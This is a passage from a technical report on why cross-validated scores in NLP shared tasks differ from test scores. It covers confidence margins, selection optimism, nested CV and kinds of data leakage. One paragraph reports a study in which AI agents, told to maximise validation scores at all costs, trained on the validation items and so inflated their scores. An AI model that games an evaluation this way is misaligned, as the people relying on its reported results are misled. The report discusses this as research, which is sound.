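SE(F1) ≈ √( F(1 − F)(2 − F) / 2n )

Suppose a system finds 53 of the 73 defamatory tweets and wrongly flags 23 others. Its F1 is 0.71 for the defamatory class and 0.96 for the rest, so its macro-F1 is 0.83, about the same as the best official score on that subtask. The margin is about ±0.08 for the defamatory-class F1 and ±0.046 for macro-F1.

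Seen against that margin, some of the agreement between CV and test scores on defamation must have been luck. The organisers scored all six of the team's submissions on the same 577 tweets, so their small gaps are closer to one confirmation than to six. (Comparisons between the submissions are less noisy than each score by itself, because an unusually hard set of tweets lowers all of them.)

A larger test set doesn't help much if one class remains tiny. The violence subtask had 4,108 test tweets and six classes. Of the 16,431 training tweets, 27 glorified violence, which suggests about seven in the test set. For seven tweets and an F1 of 0.5, the formula gives a margin of about ±0.32, although it is only a rough guide with so few items. A change in how two or three of these tweets are classified can move the F1 for glorification by 0.3, which moves the macro-F1 by 0.05 because each class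 contributes a sixth of it.

The other four rare classes, with about 18 to 49 expected test tweets each, also add noise. If all five rare classes have an F1 of about 0.44, roughly what the team's official scores imply, the macro-F1 has a margin of about ±0.08. This test set is seven times as large as the one for defamation, but its score is noisier.

Before submitting, a team can also simulate the noise in its test score by drawing 577 of its out-of-fold predictions at random, with replacement, computing the macro-F1, and repeating this a thousand times. The spread of the results shows how much the score would vary between test sets of that size. Both the formulas and this simulation assume independent items. If the test set contains many posts by each of a few authors, it holds less information than its size suggests, and the team should draw authors, with all their posts, instead of single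 posts. When Hinduja and colleagues tested their models on other datasets, they similarly resampled people instead of video frames.

### When is a gap larger than chance?

The CV score and the test score come from different items, so their random errors are roughly independent and their variances add:

SE(gap) = √( SE(CV)² + SE(test)² )

Margins combine in the same way. For defamation, the test margin was ±0.046. The CV score is based on 3,263 training tweets, 5.7 times as many, so the usual formula gives a margin of 0.046 / √5.7, or about ±0.019. That is too narrow for the reasons above. Widening it by 1.6, the factor from Bates and colleagues' simulation, gives ±0.031. This is a cautious allowance, though nobody has established the right factor for F1. The margin of the gap is then √(0.046² + 0.031²), or about ±0.055. Chance alone could explain a gap of up to five or six points on this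 subtask, and most of that uncertainty comes from the test set.

Checking whether the two intervals overlap is not an adequate substitute. Intervals of ±0.046 and ±0.031 overlap until the scores are 0.077 apart, so a team relying on overlap would dismiss some gaps larger than chance would normally produce.

The same calculation for violence gives about ±0.06 for the CV score and ±0.08 for the test score, which combine to ±0.10, or 10 points, for the gap. Three of the six submissions had gaps between −1.9 and 2.9 points, well within that range. The other three, the ensembles with a positive-class specialist, had gaps of 11.3, 12.6 and 15.2 points. The smallest of these is only just outside the margin, but the largest is hard to explain as sampling noise.

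The calculation leaves out chance variation in the particular model, which is another reason to treat a borderline gap with caution. It also ignores CV's tendency to underestimate performance slightly, which makes a CV score that is too high a little more surprising than one that is too low. The 95% margin applies to a single system chosen without looking at either score. Among 24 independent pairs of scores, about one would fall outside its margin by chance, and a team that submits the system with the best CV score out of many tends to pick one whose score is high partly by luck.

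## Which kinds of overfitting does cross-validation miss?

Teams often attribute a disappointing test score to overfitting. The word can mean three things here, and cross-validation detects only one of them.

A model overfits its training data when it learns individual items instead of patterns that carry over to new ones. An extreme case is a program that stores every training post with its label and guesses on anything else. It scores 100% on its training folds and no better than chance on the held-out fold, so CV counts this kind of overfitting in full. If a model gets 99% on its training posts and 80% in CV, it has memorised a lot, but that is no reason to expect less than 80% on the test set. (The exception is a dataset in which copies of the training posts also occur in the held-out fold, which is a form of leakage.)

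A team overfits the folds when it uses CV scores to choose features, random seeds, a decision threshold, ensemble members, or hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate). Each model is scored on posts it was not trained on, but the team has used the labels of every fold to pick the winner. The winner's CV score therefore includes selection optimism, which cannot be detected from the score alone.

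A system can also fit a quirk of the whole released dataset. Suppose the organisers collected most of the harmful posts during one election campaign. A model can learn to treat the candidates' names as signs of a harmful post, and this will help in every fold because all the folds come from the same collection. The problem appears only when the test data come from a different source, so it is a distribution-shift problem.

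*GeNeX* (Pintelas and Livieris, 2026) distinguishes training overfitting, where the score drops between training and validation data, from "validation overfitting", where it drops between validation and test data. The second category includes distribution shift as well as selection, so a team can't tell from the drop alone which of the two happened.

### How much luck is in the best score?

Suppose a team compares m candidate systems that are all equally good, with a true score of μ. Each CV score is μ plus some random error with standard deviation s. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of the m scores is on average

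μ + s · e(m)

where e(m) is the expected maximum of m draws from a standard normal distribution. The second term is the selection optimism. With 50 candidates, e(m) is 2.25, so if s is 2 points, the winning score is about 4.5 points too high, although every candidate's own CV score was unbiased before the team compared them.

The errors are usually not independent, because the team scores all candidates on the same posts. If ρ is the correlation between two candidates' errors, each error consists of a shared part and an individual part, and only the individual part affects which candidate wins. Its standard deviation is s√(1 − ρ), so the optimism becomes

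s · √(1 − ρ) · e(m)

| Candidates (m) | e(m) | Optimism for s = 2 points, ρ = 0 | Optimism for s = 2 points, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 | 2.9 |

Optimism grows slowly with the number of candidates. Five candidates produce half as much optimism as 50 do, and going from 50 to 1,000 increases it by less than half. A team therefore can't avoid the problem by trying only a few systems, but a very long search makes it only moderately worse.

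A correlation of 0.8 between the errors of two variants of one system is plausible. If two classifiers are each right on 90% of the posts and their errors are independent, exactly one of them will be right on 18% of the posts. With a correlation of 0.8, this falls to 3.6%. A team can count these disagreements in its out-of-fold predictions.

Pintelas and Livieris derive a related result for a team that trains N models and keeps the best of q checkpoints (saved versions) from each. The team has compared N × q candidates, even if it counts only the N models. The expected optimism is at most s√(2 ln(Nq)), which is 5.6 points for ten models with five checkpoints each and s = 2. The expected value is below this upper bound. It is 4.5 points for 50 independent candidates, and lower when checkpoints from the same run make very similar predictions, as they tend to do. Pintelas and Livieris add that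 building an ensemble greedily, by adding whichever model raises the validation score most, repeats the selection at every step.

Real candidates are rarely all equally good. Suppose the true scores of the 50 candidates also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the errors are independent. The best CV score will then be about 6.4 points above the average candidate's true score. On average, half of that lead is real and half is luck. Choosing by CV is still worthwhile, because the chosen system is 3.2 points better than the average candidate, but its CV score is also 3.2 points too high.

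### Tuning on data with nothing to learn

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured selection optimism on simulated data, where they knew the true error. Each dataset resembled those common in genetics, with 20 samples in each of two classes and 6,000 features per sample. Every feature had the same distribution in both classes, so any classifier would be wrong half the time on new data. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, tuned a classifier on each, and tested it on 20,000 new samples.

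One of Varma and Simon's classifiers, shrunken centroids, pulls each class's average profile towards the overall mean, then assigns a sample to the class with the nearer average. They tuned only the strength of this pull, using ten-fold CV. The chosen setting had a mean CV error of 37.8% but a true error of 50.0%. They also tuned two settings of a support vector machine by leave-one-out CV, in which every fold is a single sample. Its mean CV error was 41.7%, and its true error was also 50.0%. They repeated the support vector machine's feature selection inside every fold, so its bias came from tuning alone. For both classifiers, the CV error was more than 20 percentage points too low on over a fifth of the datasets.

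These biases are large mainly because there were only 40 samples. With 40 independent samples and a true error of 50%, the standard deviation of an error rate is about 8 points. A bias of 12.2 points is therefore about 1.5 standard deviations, which is what the formula gives for ten independent candidates. With 800 samples, 1.5 standard deviations would be less than 3 points, which is still as large as many differences between neighbouring teams on a leaderboard.

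### When tuning makes the system worse

Selection optimism inflates the predicted test score but does not by itself make the submitted system worse. However, noisy CV scores can also lead a team to abandon a good system for a worse one.

In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) show that tuning hyperparameters can overfit the CV score itself. On each of 1,000 simulated datasets of 64 items, an optimiser adjusted a classifier's hyperparameters step by step to reduce the four-fold CV error. The average CV error fell throughout, but the average true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps, then slowly rose as the hyperparameters began to fit chance features of the 64 items.

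They conclude that low variance in the CV score matters at least as much as low bias when choosing between systems. A bias shared by all candidates doesn't change their ranking, but if the scores are noisy, the top candidate may be a mediocre one that scored well by chance.

This kind of luck can inflate the CV score more when there are more hyperparameters to tune. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of the same classifier on 13 benchmark datasets. The simple version had one scale for all features, and the flexible version had a separate scale for each. The flexible version is equivalent to the simple one when all its scales are equal, so with perfect tuning it would never be worse. In practice, its test error was significantly higher on most of the datasets and significantly lower on only one. On a heart disease dataset, its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version,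 even though it scored better on the CV criterion used for tuning.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) is a large reanalysis of published tuning experiments that shows how often this happens. Schneider and colleagues call a run overtuned if a configuration that had the best validation score earlier in the search would have done better on the test data than the final choice. They left out runs in which tuning had barely improved the test score. Among the rest, about 60% showed no overtuning. In about 10%, the final choice did worse on the test data than the default or the first configuration tried.

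They also modelled the gap between validation and test scores in one of these collections, in which every run had tried 500 random configurations on a two-class problem. Adding up the estimated effects gives a rough picture for accuracy. With 500 labelled items and CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, the winner's score was about 5 points too high when the team used a single held-out part and 3 points too high with five-fold CV. Repeating five-fold CV five times reduced this to about 2 points. For a penalised linear model, the five-fold figure was only 1 point. With 5,000 items instead of 500, the gap for CatBoost under five-fold CV shrank to about half a point. (The model assumes that these effects simply add up, which is unlikely to be exactly true.)

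The estimate of 3 points is close to what the formula gives. If accuracy is about 80%, s is 1.8 points for 500 items, and the best score among 500 equally good candidates whose scores have a correlation of 0.8 would be 2.4 points too high.

### How nested cross-validation works

The standard remedy is to treat selection as part of training. In nested cross-validation, the team repeats the whole search inside each outer training part, so the fold used for scoring plays no role in the choice. With 1,000 posts, five outer folds, five inner folds and 50 candidates, the team compares all 50 candidates by five-fold cross-validation on 800 posts, scores the chosen one on the other 200, and repeats this for each outer fold.

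1. Set aside the first outer fold of 200 posts.
2. Split the other 800 posts into five inner folds, score all 50 candidates by CV on them, and pick the winner.
3. Train the winner on all 800 posts and score it on the 200 that the team set aside.
4. Do the same for the other four outer folds and combine the five scores.
5. For the submission, run the search once more on all 1,000 posts.

Varma and Simon tested nested CV on their simulated data, leaving out one sample at a time in the outer loop. For shrunken centroids on data without signal, nested CV gave a mean error of 54.2%, against a true error of 50.0%. For the support vector machine, on data in which ten of the 6,000 features differed between the classes, it gave 35.3% against a true 32.0%. The estimates were no longer strongly optimistic, but slightly pessimistic.

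Varma and Simon attribute this pessimism to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that can't explain it when there is no signal, because more data would not help. A more likely explanation is that holding out one sample from a balanced dataset always leaves its class in the minority among the training samples. The same effect occurred in a stronger form with the majority-label classifier that Nachum and colleagues studied.

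On real data the correction is usually smaller. On their 13 benchmark datasets, Cawley and Talbot compared tuning two hyperparameters once on all the data before ten-fold CV with tuning them separately inside each fold. Tuning beforehand made the error look lower on every dataset, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points (median 0.2). These datasets had a few hundred to a few thousand items, and most shared-task teams make far more choices than the values of two hyperparameters.

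Tuning outside the folds can also distort comparisons between methods, because it inflates scores most for the methods whose tuning is least reliable. Cawley and Talbot examined a common shortcut in which researchers tune on the first five splits of a dataset and reuse the median settings for all the others. On the heart disease data, this lowered the apparent error of one classifier by 1.01 points and of another by 0.27, enough to reverse a close ranking. Ordinary cross-validation distorts comparisons between a heavily tuned system and an untuned baseline in the same way.

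The main drawback of nested CV is the extra computation it requires. The example above needs 5 × (5 × 50 + 1) = 1,255 training runs, compared with 250 for ordinary CV. At ten minutes per run on one machine, that takes almost nine days instead of less than two.

Nested CV also has limits that more computing would not remove. It scores the search procedure rather than the system the team submits, and the search may pick a different winner in each of the five outer folds. It accounts only for choices the team has automated. If someone reads through the incorrect predictions, rewrites a prompt and runs nested CV again, the outer score becomes a selection criterion too, and after ten such rounds the team is again picking the best of ten. Nested CV also does not correct for preprocessing done on all the data beforehand, or for test data that differ from the training data.

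### A cheaper correction

Tibshirani and Tibshirani, in *A Bias Correction for the Minimum Error Rate in Cross-validation*, propose an estimate of selection optimism that needs no additional training. Let e_k(θ) be the error in fold k with setting θ. Let θ* be the setting with the lowest error over all K folds, and θ_k the setting with the lowest error in fold k alone. The estimated optimism is

(1/K) · Σ [e_k(θ*) − e_k(θ_k)]

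and the team adds it to the CV error. The idea is that the best setting for a single fold looks better on that fold than it really is, and that this exaggeration resembles the one for the whole dataset. In an example with measurements of 4,718 genes, the lowest CV error was 4.7%, the corrected error was 7.4%, and the error on a separate test set was 8%.

The correction can never be negative, and it can be much too large when folds are small. In a simulation with 40 items and no signal, a nearest-neighbour classifier had a CV error of 43.0% and a corrected error of 57.7%, while the true error was 50%. Each fold contained only four items, so at least one setting often did well on a fold by luck. The same is likely to happen with macro-F1 when a fold contains five or six examples of a rare class.

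Tibshirani and Tibshirani's conclusion that optimism matters only when features far outnumber items seems too strong. Optimism never exceeded 3 points in simulations with 400 items and 100 features, but those simulations tuned each classifier on its own, whereas a shared-task team also chooses between classifiers, seeds and ensembles. Cawley and Talbot also found more than a point of optimism on a dataset with only nine features.

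### Why large competitions show so little overfitting

Public leaderboards on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, are a good test of whether selection optimism is always a serious problem. If it were, many of their scores should be inflated. Kaggle divides each test set at random into a public part, whose scores teams see during the competition, and a private part that decides the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

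Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting. In 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was mostly within 2 points and was negative about as often as positive. Among the top tenth of submissions, which should be the most overfitted, some competitions had inflated public scores, typically by 1 point or less. They suggest that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than reuse of test data.

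The large size of the test sets explains much of this. Among the competitions scored by accuracy, the one with the most submissions (35,247) had 249,344 items in the public part of its test set. The standard deviation of an accuracy score on that many items is at most 0.1 percentage points. Even if all the submissions had been equally good and their errors independent, the best public score would have been only about 0.4 points too high.

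Similarity between models reduces the effect further. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that many submissions were correlated because teams used the same standard libraries. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites a 2019 proof by Mania and colleagues that reusing a test set does less damage when the models agree on most items. It also cites a result by Feldman and colleagues that accuracy is harder to overfit when there are many classes.

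Bertran and colleagues propose another explanation, that successful systems are simple to describe. They had AI agents develop models on eight datasets, with up to several hundred attempts per dataset and validation sets of at least 5,000 items. Validation scores stayed close to the scores on data that the agents never saw. A second AI then compressed each successful strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and a fresh agent followed the prompt without access to the validation data. It matched the original to within 5% in 38 of 41 cases. A prompt that short can't carry much information about the chance features of a validation set, so most of the improvement must have been real.

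The result depended on what the agents could see. When Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation items and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Some agents had trained on the validation items. Few teams would do that on purpose, but a team running CV can see every label, whereas a Kaggle leaderboard returns one number per submission.

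Another experiment with AI agents shows that how a team computes its scores can matter more than how often it looks at them. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 30 past Kaggle competitions and measured the percentage of human entries they beat. When the agents split the data themselves and reported their own validation scores, for example from five-fold CV, they reached 56.8% after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72. When the researchers fixed one split for all candidates, hid its labels and did the scoring, the agents reached 71.8% after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72. Choosing the final system on the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on untouched data.

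Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the trouble came from noisy evaluation rather than overfitting. In this report's terms, much of it was selection optimism. When each candidate has a different split, the differences in difficulty no longer cancel, so a candidate that draws an easy split gets a high score and wins. Bugs also contributed, including evaluation code that gave perfect scores regardless of the data. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much the fixed split helped by itself.

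However, drawing new splits during a search can lead to a better system even when it widens the gap between validation and test scores. Schneider and colleagues studied searches that drew a new held-out part for every configuration. This widened the gap between validation and test AUC by about 0.055, as the formula would predict for less correlated errors. But the chosen systems did slightly better on the test data, possibly because no single unlucky split could affect the whole search.

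### Why small shared tasks may differ

The reassuring studies mostly concern large validation sets. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting through reuse, and many shared tasks release far fewer labelled items than that. They set aside five of their 34 accuracy competitions as outliers because the public scores were clearly inflated. One had an improper split. The others had test sets that were small in practice, such as 90 public items, or about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. They argue that even these are not examples of overfitting through reuse, partly because in several of them the inflation was smaller for the best submissions. But a typical shared task is more like these outliers than like a competition with 249,344 public items.

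Theoretical guarantees also weaken as the validation set gets smaller. Bertran and colleagues prove a bound for searches in which the agent learns only whether each new model beats the previous best. With 50 attempts and 5,000 validation items, the true accuracy of the seventh model to take the lead is within 4.7 points of its validation accuracy, with 95% confidence. With 500 items, the bound is about 15 points, which is too wide to be useful.

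Rare classes shrink the effective sample further. Feldman's result about many classes concerns accuracy, which weights every item equally. Under macro-F1, a candidate gains one to two points if it happens to correctly classify three more of GermEval's 27 tweets glorifying violence. Searching over seeds, thresholds or ensembles tends to find such candidates.

On the GermEval violence subtask, the three largest gaps were between 11 and 15 points, and selection can explain only part of them. With s at about 3 points, picking the best of 50 equally good candidates would inflate the CV score by about 3 points if their errors had a correlation of 0.8, and by less than 7 if their errors were independent.

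## How does information leak between folds?

Selection optimism arises even without leakage. Leakage occurs when information about the held-out posts reaches the model before it predicts them, so it does better on them than it would on new posts. The model usually has no such advantage on the hidden test set, because the organisers withhold the labels, so the CV score ends up higher than the test score.

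Such mistakes are common in published research. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 reviews from 17 fields and found leakage in every field, affecting 294 papers. Their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Princeton University), had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. They suspect even this is "a vast underestimate" (*Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, AI Snake Oil). The share of affected papers ranged from 18 of 122 in a review of neuroimaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging, but the reviewers looked for different errors, so the shares are not comparable.

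Kapoor and Narayanan consider competitions better protected against leakage because impartial organisers prepare the data and no participant has the test set. This protects the official score, but a team running its own cross-validation has all the labels, as a scientist does, and can make the same mistakes.

Two recent studies measured the effects of several leaks by running clean and leaky versions of the same analysis on the same splits. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, made 600 such comparisons on eight datasets, and *Which Leakage Types Matter?* covers 2,047 datasets. Both used tabular data instead of text, so their figures are only a rough guide for language tasks. They measured AUC, and a "point" below means 0.01 AUC.

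### Posts that belong together

Random folds split related items between the training and held-out data, such as posts by one author, replies in one thread, passages from one document or recordings of one patient. A model can then recognise the author or the patient instead of the property it is supposed to detect.

Suppose the 1,000 posts come from 200 authors with five posts each. With five random folds, 99.8% of the posts have at least one other post by the same author in the training part. Suppose also that a classifier gets 75% of posts right from their content alone. For 60% of the posts it recognises the author's style and copies the label of that author's other posts, which is correct 95% of the time because most authors are consistently harmful or consistently harmless. Its accuracy is then

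- with random folds: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87
- with grouped folds, which keep all of an author's posts together: 0.75

If all the test posts come from new authors, the official accuracy will be about 0.75, and random folds will have overestimated it by 12 percentage points. This gap is 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.75), so it disappears if the model can't recognise authors, or if an author's other posts predict the label no better than the content does.

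The one grouped comparison in *Which Leakage Types Matter?* showed a much smaller effect. On ad-click data, random folds gave an AUC only 0.01 higher than folds that kept each advertisement together. One possible reason is that clicks on the same advertisement vary from viewer to viewer. The study could not test more such datasets because most public ones have had their identifiers removed. Patient data may leak more, since a person's recordings often share both a diagnosis and patterns specific to that person. *Model validation in machine learning* gives the example of a random split that puts overlapping segments of one brain recording on both sides. It lists two warning signs: a score that is much higher with random folds than with grouped ones, and features that let a model identify the person.

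Near-copies of one text are an extreme case. On social media these include reposts, quotations and copied slogans. Sharma added exact copies of 20% of the held-out items, with their labels, to the training data. This raised AUC by 1.5 points on average, by 2.6 for random forests (which average many decision trees) and by 0.7 for logistic regression. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* found a similar pattern across six methods. Naive Bayes, which can hardly memorise single items, gained the least from copies, and unrestricted decision trees, which can memorise all of them, usually gained the most. Large neural networks can also memorise, so a few hundred reposts may inflate the score of a fine-tuned language model more than that of a simple word-count classifier, although neither study tested this.

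### Preprocessing with all the data

Many systems choose or transform their features before training a classifier. If a team does this once on all the posts and then runs CV, the held-out posts have already influenced the features. How much this inflates the CV score depends mostly on whether the step used the held-out posts' labels.

In the textbook example, 200 posts have labels assigned by coin flips, and each post has 10,000 random numbers as features, so no classifier can be right more than half the time on new posts. Suppose a team first picks the 25 features that correlate most strongly with the labels of all 200 posts, and then cross-validates a classifier on those 25.

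1. The correlation between a random feature and the labels varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√200, or about 0.07.
2. The 25 strongest of 10,000 such correlations average about 0.23 in size.
3. These correlations are accidental, but they hold across the 200 posts, so on average they hold in the training folds and in the held-out fold alike.
4. Adding up the 25 features, each with the right sign, separates the averages of the two classes by about 2.4 standard deviations, which is enough to classify about 88% of the posts correctly.

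With only 60 posts, the accidental correlations are larger, and the same calculation gives about 99%. The accuracy on new posts is 50% in both cases.

scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls* runs this experiment with 200 items, 10,000 features and a classifier made of boosted decision trees. Selecting the 25 features before the split gave an accuracy of 0.76 on held-out items, and selecting them on the training part alone gave 0.50. It can get worse with real measurements. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes a reanalysis of gene data by Ambroise and McLachlan in 2002, with fewer than 100 samples and thousands of genes. In one case the leave-one-out error was zero even after they had scrambled the labels.

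When there is a real signal, leakage makes it look stronger than it is. In *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data*, McLachlan, Chevelu and Zhu (2008) used the activity of 5,422 genes to predict whether breast cancer would spread in 78 patients. They computed the ten-fold cross-validation error with genes selected on all patients, and again with genes selected separately on each fold's training data.

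| Genes kept | Error, selection before CV | Error, selection in each fold |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15% | 29% |
| 64 | 10% | 33% |
| 256 | 17% | 29% |
| 5,422 (all) | 37% | 37% |

The two columns agree only in the last row, where there was nothing to select. Even the 29% error estimated for the best number of genes was too low, because they had chosen that number by its CV error. When they also made this choice inside the folds (a form of nested CV), the error rose to 37%. Always predicting the more common outcome would have been wrong for 44% of the patients, so a system with an apparent error of 10% had learned little.

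Such accidents are less likely in data with fewer features. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, selecting features before the split added 0.1 points of AUC on average where items outnumbered features, and 1.8 points where there was more than one feature for every ten items. Word-count features from a few thousand posts easily exceed that ratio. A team that fine-tunes a language model on the raw text usually doesn't do feature selection.

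Steps that ignore the labels matter much less. Sharma found that computing the mean and variance for scaling on all the data lowered AUC by 0.01 points on average, and that filling in missing values with overall medians lowered it by 0.11. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, none of nine such conditions raised AUC by as much as half a point. Building a vocabulary from all the posts also ignores the labels and should usually be harmless, but keeping only the words that best separate the classes is feature selection, which uses the labels. Sharma cautions that these small averages don't guarantee small effects in general, since Moscovich and Rosset have shown that preprocessing without labels can bias CV in either direction.

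A feature calculated from labels is riskier. Suppose a team replaces each hashtag with the share of posts using it that are harmful. If only two posts use a hashtag, each post's own label determines half of that share. Sharma tested this with random categories unrelated to the labels. The leak raised the AUC of logistic regression by 5.9 points with about two items per category, 2.9 with five and 0.6 with fifty. Grouped folds do not help if the feature is computed before the split. In an example from *bioLeak* (2026), which presents leak-detection software, adding each person's average label as a feature raised the cross-validated AUC from 0.54 to 0.92, even though each person's records were all in the same fold.

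### Stacking

The same weakness is easier to overlook in stacking, where a second-stage classifier takes the scores of one or more first-stage models as features and learns to combine them. A first-stage model's score for a post it was trained on partly reflects having been fitted to that post's label.

Suppose a first-stage model classifies 99% of its training posts correctly and 75% of new ones. A team trains it on all 1,000 posts, saves its scores for them, and cross-validates only the second stage. The second stage learns to rely almost entirely on the first-stage score. Cross-validated accuracy is about 99% because the first stage was trained on the labels of the held-out posts too, but accuracy on the test set is about 75%.

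Leaky stacking also makes the submitted system worse, because the second stage learns the wrong weights. It may ignore a model that overfits less and gets 80% of new posts right, because that model scored lower on the training posts. Selecting features on all the data makes the CV score misleading, but the final system is still sound, since it should use all the labelled posts anyway.

The remedy is to give the second stage out-of-fold predictions, so that no first-stage model scores a post it was trained on. A small indirect leak remains if the team makes these predictions once and then cross-validates the second stage on them. A held-out post's label never affects its own first-stage score, but it helped train the models that scored the other posts. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Simon Roth predicted that this would inflate the score noticeably, but found that out-of-fold stacking gave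 slightly lower scores than the clean comparison.

### Copies and synthetic examples

When one class is rare, teams often add more examples of it. The simplest method is to copy existing ones. SMOTE, a popular alternative, creates artificial examples by interpolating between a rare example and its nearest neighbours. Both methods leak information between folds if the team applies them before splitting the data.

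In the earlier example of 100 harmful and 900 harmless posts, suppose we duplicate the harmful posts so that each appears nine times. Random folds will then almost certainly leave a copy of every held-out harmful post in the training part. A model that only memorises its training posts would find nearly all the held-out harmful posts, but almost none of those in the test set.

Copying before the split also raises the score of a model that memorises nothing. The classifier in the earlier confusion matrix found 75% of the harmful posts and flagged 5% of the harmless ones. With 900 posts in each class, it would have 675 correct flags and 45 false alarms, which would raise its precision from 62.5% to 94% and its F1 from 0.68 to 0.83. This gain disappears on the test set because it has the original mix of classes.

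The effect is among the largest measured for any leak. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, oversampling raised AUC by 0.25 with 50 items, 0.11 with 500 and 0.07 with 2,000. SMOTE inflated scores about as much as plain copying. The paper is inconsistent about whether copies crossed between folds, but increases of this size would be hard to explain if they had not. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a dataset on customers who cancel their contracts, compared SMOTE with class weighting, which makes errors on the rare class count more in training. When both used the same faulty order of steps, only SMOTE inflated the score. Class weighting adds no items, so it creates no copies that could cross between folds.

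*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the oversampling method's history, cites a 2021 finding by Vandewiele and colleagues that more than 20 studies on predicting premature birth had reported near-perfect scores, which collapsed once the data were split before oversampling. Of the 71 papers on new SMOTE methods that the review examined, 34 state that they resampled only the training data and 36 do not say. The numbers reported in the remaining paper imply that its authors oversampled all the data before splitting them. *Class-Dependent Hybrid Data Augmentation for Multiclass Migraine Classification under Severe Class Imbalance* (2026) reports that scores for classifying migraine types also fell substantially when augmentation was confined to the training folds, and that a difference between accuracy and macro-F1 became visible.

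Examples written by a language model can leak in the same way. Suppose a team asks a model for ten paraphrases of each of the 27 tweets that glorify violence, adds them to the data, and then makes the folds. Whenever one of the 27 is held out, the training part contains several paraphrases of it with the correct label. Asking for new tweets "in the style of" the 27 is less direct, but the model may still reuse their names, slogans and phrasing. To avoid this, the team has to generate a separate set of examples for each fold, with prompts that show only tweets from that fold's training part.

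Nobody seems to have measured how much this leakage inflates cross-validated scores, but one recent study guarded against two possible sources of it. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) describes a patent classifier trained partly on texts written by a language model. Before training, the researchers removed patents from the same family as a validation or test patent, and synthetic texts that were too similar to a real one in those sets. After this filtering, the word-based similarity between synthetic training texts and real test texts averaged 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the closest pair still reached 0.91.

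The study also found that 79–91% of the synthetic texts mentioned the name of a category, compared with 50% of the real ones. Synthetic texts may therefore be easier to classify, so leaving them in the held-out folds can inflate the CV score even if none of them is a paraphrase. The score should be computed only on real posts.

### Random folds over time

Random folds split posts without regard to date. If a new insult spreads in March, a model trained on posts from February and April will have learned it before predicting the held-out posts from March. Organisers often collect the test set later than the training data, so it can contain insults that appear nowhere in the training posts.

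*Which Leakage Types Matter?* measured leakage across time on 14 datasets with real timestamps by comparing random splits with splits that trained only on earlier items. Training only on earlier items leaves less data, so the random splits used training sets of the same size. Random splits gave an AUC 2.3 points higher on average. As a check, the paper made the same comparison on 92 series of currency prices, where past prices should be of little use for predicting future ones, and found a difference of −0.6 points.

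The difference varied widely. It was positive in only 8 of the 14 datasets, and for credit card fraud it was 12 points on a sample of 20,000 transactions but 1.3 points on all 284,000. Random folds seem to be harmless for many datasets with dates, but badly misleading for a few in which the subject changes quickly. Online abuse and political argument probably change quickly enough to be among those few, though none of the 14 datasets covered them. If the organisers drew the test set at random from the same months as the training data, random folds match it well and dates cause no gap between the cross-validated and test scores.

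### Pretrained language models

Most current systems start from a language model pretrained on a large part of the public web. If the pretraining data included the shared task's released data, no arrangement of folds can keep the held-out posts unseen, because every fold model starts from the same pretrained weights. A team that only prompts a model, without training it, has the same problem. Tasks that reuse older public datasets are most at risk, since labeled copies may have been online for years. A newly written test set wasn't in the pretraining data, so this leakage raises the cross-validated score but not the test score.

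Overlap between benchmarks and training corpora is widespread. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched several public corpora for benchmark questions. In one, DCLM-baseline, it found 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models a few test items from each of 20 benchmarks and let them continue the text. Some models wrote out other items from the same benchmark, with questions, options and answers that were not in the input.

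How much this raises a score depends on how often the model saw the items. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of a seven-billion-parameter model. One was fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples, the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three full copies of six benchmarks. The second scored 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% for the first. For *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers pretrained dozens of models on corpora with different numbers of copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies and model size, and improved sharply at around 100 copies. So a dataset that occurs once or twice in a huge corpus may have little effect, although a one-word label could be easier to memorise than a worked solution.

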